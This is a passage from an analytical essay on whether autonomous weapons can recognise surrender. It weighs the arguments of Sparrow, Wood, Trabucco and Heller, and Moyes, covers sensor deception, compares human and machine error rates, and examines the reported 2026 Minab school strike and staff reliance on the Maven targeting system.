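Because the drone can't take prisoners, the surrender it is meant to detect is itself less clear-cut. Sparrow points out that if nobody is nearby to accept a surrender, people who gave up sincerely would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Their enemies might then see every surrender to a drone as a trick, which Sparrow says would be disastrous.

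### Deceiving the sensors

People can also fool a weapon without making any gesture. During the Vietnam War, communist soldiers drew American bombs onto empty jungle by playing recordings of vehicles to hidden microphones and leaving bags of urine beside sensors that detect people. Researchers have since made image classifiers mistake a model turtle for a rifle, and shown that false satellite-navigation signals can send a vehicle to the wrong place. Published demonstrations mostly use civilian systems, because armies keep their weapons' software secret. These demonstrations show that the weaknesses exist, but not how often a trick would work against a particular weapon.

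Simple concealment already works against automatic targeting. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that the technology finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

The law treats these tricks differently. Hiding a tank under branches is a lawful ruse, while painting a red cross on it to get close enough to attack is perfidy. The danger to bystanders doesn't follow this legal distinction. Suppose an army makes its tanks give off the same heat pattern as buses so that a weapon ignores them. If the other side then adjusts the weapon to attack that pattern, it will also attack buses. As on the review site, retraining against fakers also harms people who never faked anything, but here those people are killed.

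### Whether the law asks for mind-reading

Wood argues that Sparrow and other critics mistake what the law requires. The treaty requires a combatant to *clearly express* an intention to surrender, so the attacker doesn't have to work out what anyone is thinking. Recognised gestures also tend to leave a person unable to fight, as laying down arms does. Someone who waves a white flag and keeps shooting has no protection. Wood thinks that machines can recognise these patterns reliably, and cites claims, though not published test results, that some South Korean sentry systems already do. A sentry that watches one stretch of ground also works in a narrow domain.

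This is a good reply to Sparrow's point about intentions, because the law puts the burden of clarity on the person surrendering. But it doesn't remove the problem of the 90 fakers, who express an intention to surrender as clearly as the other ten do. A weapon that follows Wood's reading therefore spares all of them. That may be the right result, but an army whose weapons do this will be tempted to change the rule.

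Wood argues more broadly that the duty to distinguish falls on people and their attacks, not on weapons. Neither a rifle nor a bomb can recognise surrender. In Wood's example, a commander can either destroy a headquarters with a bomb that would kill everyone inside, including up to ten civilians, or use a drone that would kill three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood says the commander would normally have to choose the drone.

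The drone may be an improvement if it replaces a bomb, but worse if it replaces a squad of soldiers who would accept a surrender. It also provides more information than a bomber's crew would have. Wood says that what attackers should recognise depends on the information reasonably available to them, so an infantryman in a trench is legally expected to recognise more than a pilot overhead. A drone hovering in a doorway is in a position more like the infantryman's, and better sensors would make a mistake harder to excuse.

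Wood accepts much of this, and says in an endnote that all autonomous weapons will arguably need at least a minimal way to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless commanders limit how the weapons are used, for example to single strikes. Wood and Sparrow therefore disagree less than it first seems, and mostly about how many uses such limits would rule out.

### How often soldiers get it wrong

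Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, argue that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. They cite an estimate that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces lost 35 armoured vehicles, 27 of them to their own fire. In one case in Afghanistan, American soldiers fired on women and girls who were cutting grass, killing one and injuring four. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and assumed the women and girls were men because they were carrying the grass in their headscarves instead of wearing them.

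The New York Times found similar errors in the Pentagon's files on its air war in the Middle East. In 2015, American forces in Iraq saw a man drag a child into a building, took the child for an "unknown heavy object," and struck the building.

Trabucco and Heller note that machines don't get tired or frightened, and that being armed doesn't make them more likely to see guns that aren't there. A machine also has no life to protect, so it can wait and look again where a soldier might feel forced to shoot. The ability to wait is probably the best argument for machines when people surrender, since it gives them time to make their intentions clear.

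The available figures don't show that machines are more accurate overall. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put the Maven system, which the US military uses to find and select targets, at about 60 percent accuracy in identifying objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer software may well do better, but none of these figures measures how often people or machines recognise surrender. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared the two, and they call for a study testing people and machines on each of the separate tasks involved.

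They also dispute an earlier paper in which, by their account, Wood and Steven Umbrello argued that autonomous weapons could not be used on the battlefield because the weapons couldn't reliably detect when someone was out of the fight. Wood defends the opposite view in the 2026 article, so at least one specialist has changed position without any such comparison.

### Avoiding the question

A commander could restrict autonomous weapons to situations where surrender hardly ever arises, which Sparrow considers the most promising option. A submerged submarine can't wave a flag, and a tank crew's signals are distinctive enough for a machine to learn. Infantry in a city or a jungle are the worst case. Trabucco and Heller similarly suggest limiting the weapons to unquestionably lawful categories of target, though this would make them somewhat less useful.

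Other restrictions leave larger gaps:

- A person could approve every attack. The weapon would then be useless when the enemy jams its radio link, and a hurried approval may add little.
- The weapon could attack only units that are firing. Enemy troops would learn to stop when it came near, which is lawful and would let them move about safely.
- Every soldier could carry a radio beacon that signals surrender. Like a shared grammar, this would remove any doubt about which signal someone had sent. But militias wouldn't have beacons, soldiers would lose them, and anyone could switch one on dishonestly.

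In his 2019 paper *Target Profiles*, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, proposes regulating target profiles, the sets of conditions under which weapons apply force. An anti-personnel mine's profile might be any pressure above 10 kilograms, which a soldier, a child or a goat could exert. In this report's terms, the profile is a classifier, and the commander has to know what it will label a target besides the intended targets.

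A surrender detector adds a second profile, of things the weapon should not attack. Moyes is wary of such profiles because they put the burden on protected people to look protected, make the weapon harder to predict, and may encourage commanders to use it in places they would otherwise have avoided. He suggests, among other rules, that commanders should not count on such a feature when they estimate the harm to civilians. He would also ban all profiles that represent people, and limit the area and time in which a weapon can operate.

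A torpedo can take up to forty minutes to reach a ship. If the ship surrenders before it hits, Sparrow considers the result a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired had checked the target. A robot submarine that hunts for months may attack a ship that no person has ever assessed. Sparrow is undecided about whether that could be acceptable if the risk were low enough.

### An error that needed no deceiver

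On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 120 children. Nobody had disguised the school as anything else, and no autonomous weapon selected it as a target.

The fullest account comes from American press reports in September, which cite officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon investigation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) summarises them in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*. Years earlier, American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or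 inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

This is the temporal gap in Kim and colleagues' checklist, where a claim was true when someone checked it but not when someone used it. The reports also describe a receiver that assumed more than the sender promised. If the reports are right, the staff treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was current, although Palantir says checking the record wasn't its job.

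Earlier reports gave technology a smaller role. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was unlikely to be new technology and more likely to be human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources. The accounts are partly compatible, since people can rely too much on a tool that works as intended. All of them depend on unnamed officials, so how much Maven contributed remains uncertain.

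The official findings could help, but the Pentagon had not published them by mid-October 2026. WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States responsible and that a formal investigation had begun. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. In October, DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials would withhold the findings until after the November elections, and noted that the government had still not admitted to the strike.

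A fairly simple check might have prevented the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would be a good defence against stale records, but an enemy who knew about it could easily label a barracks as a school on a public map.

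### Facts, law and ethics

Some of the disagreement over surrender is about facts that tests could establish. Nobody has published figures on how often machines and soldiers miss a genuine surrender under the same conditions, or how often people would fake surrender to a weapon that can't take prisoners. Another factual question is what Central Command's staff expected of Maven, and the unpublished report may contain the answer.

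Other parts are legal. Sparrow asks whether the ban on ordering "no survivors" requires an army to preserve a real chance to surrender, or only forbids it to remove that chance on purpose. It is also unclear whether launching a weapon counts as attacking everyone who might fit its target profile. If it does, the person who launches it may be responsible for attacking someone who surrendered hours after the launch. States could settle these questions by treaty, but not with a more accurate sensor.

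How accurately a machine must recognise surrender is an ethical question. Sparrow describes three possible standards: the actual performance of soldiers, the performance we expect of conscientious soldiers, and near perfection. Suppose soldiers in general miss 5 percent of surrenders, conscientious ones miss 2 percent, and a machine misses 4 percent. Someone who wants the fewest deaths would send the machine in place of ordinary soldiers, but someone who thinks each surrendering person is owed a conscientious effort would not. Moyes would object even if the machine made no errors, because it would still reduce people to sensor readings before killing them. Trabucco and Heller reply that banning a weapon that makes fewer mistakes would mean accepting more deaths so that humans do the killing.
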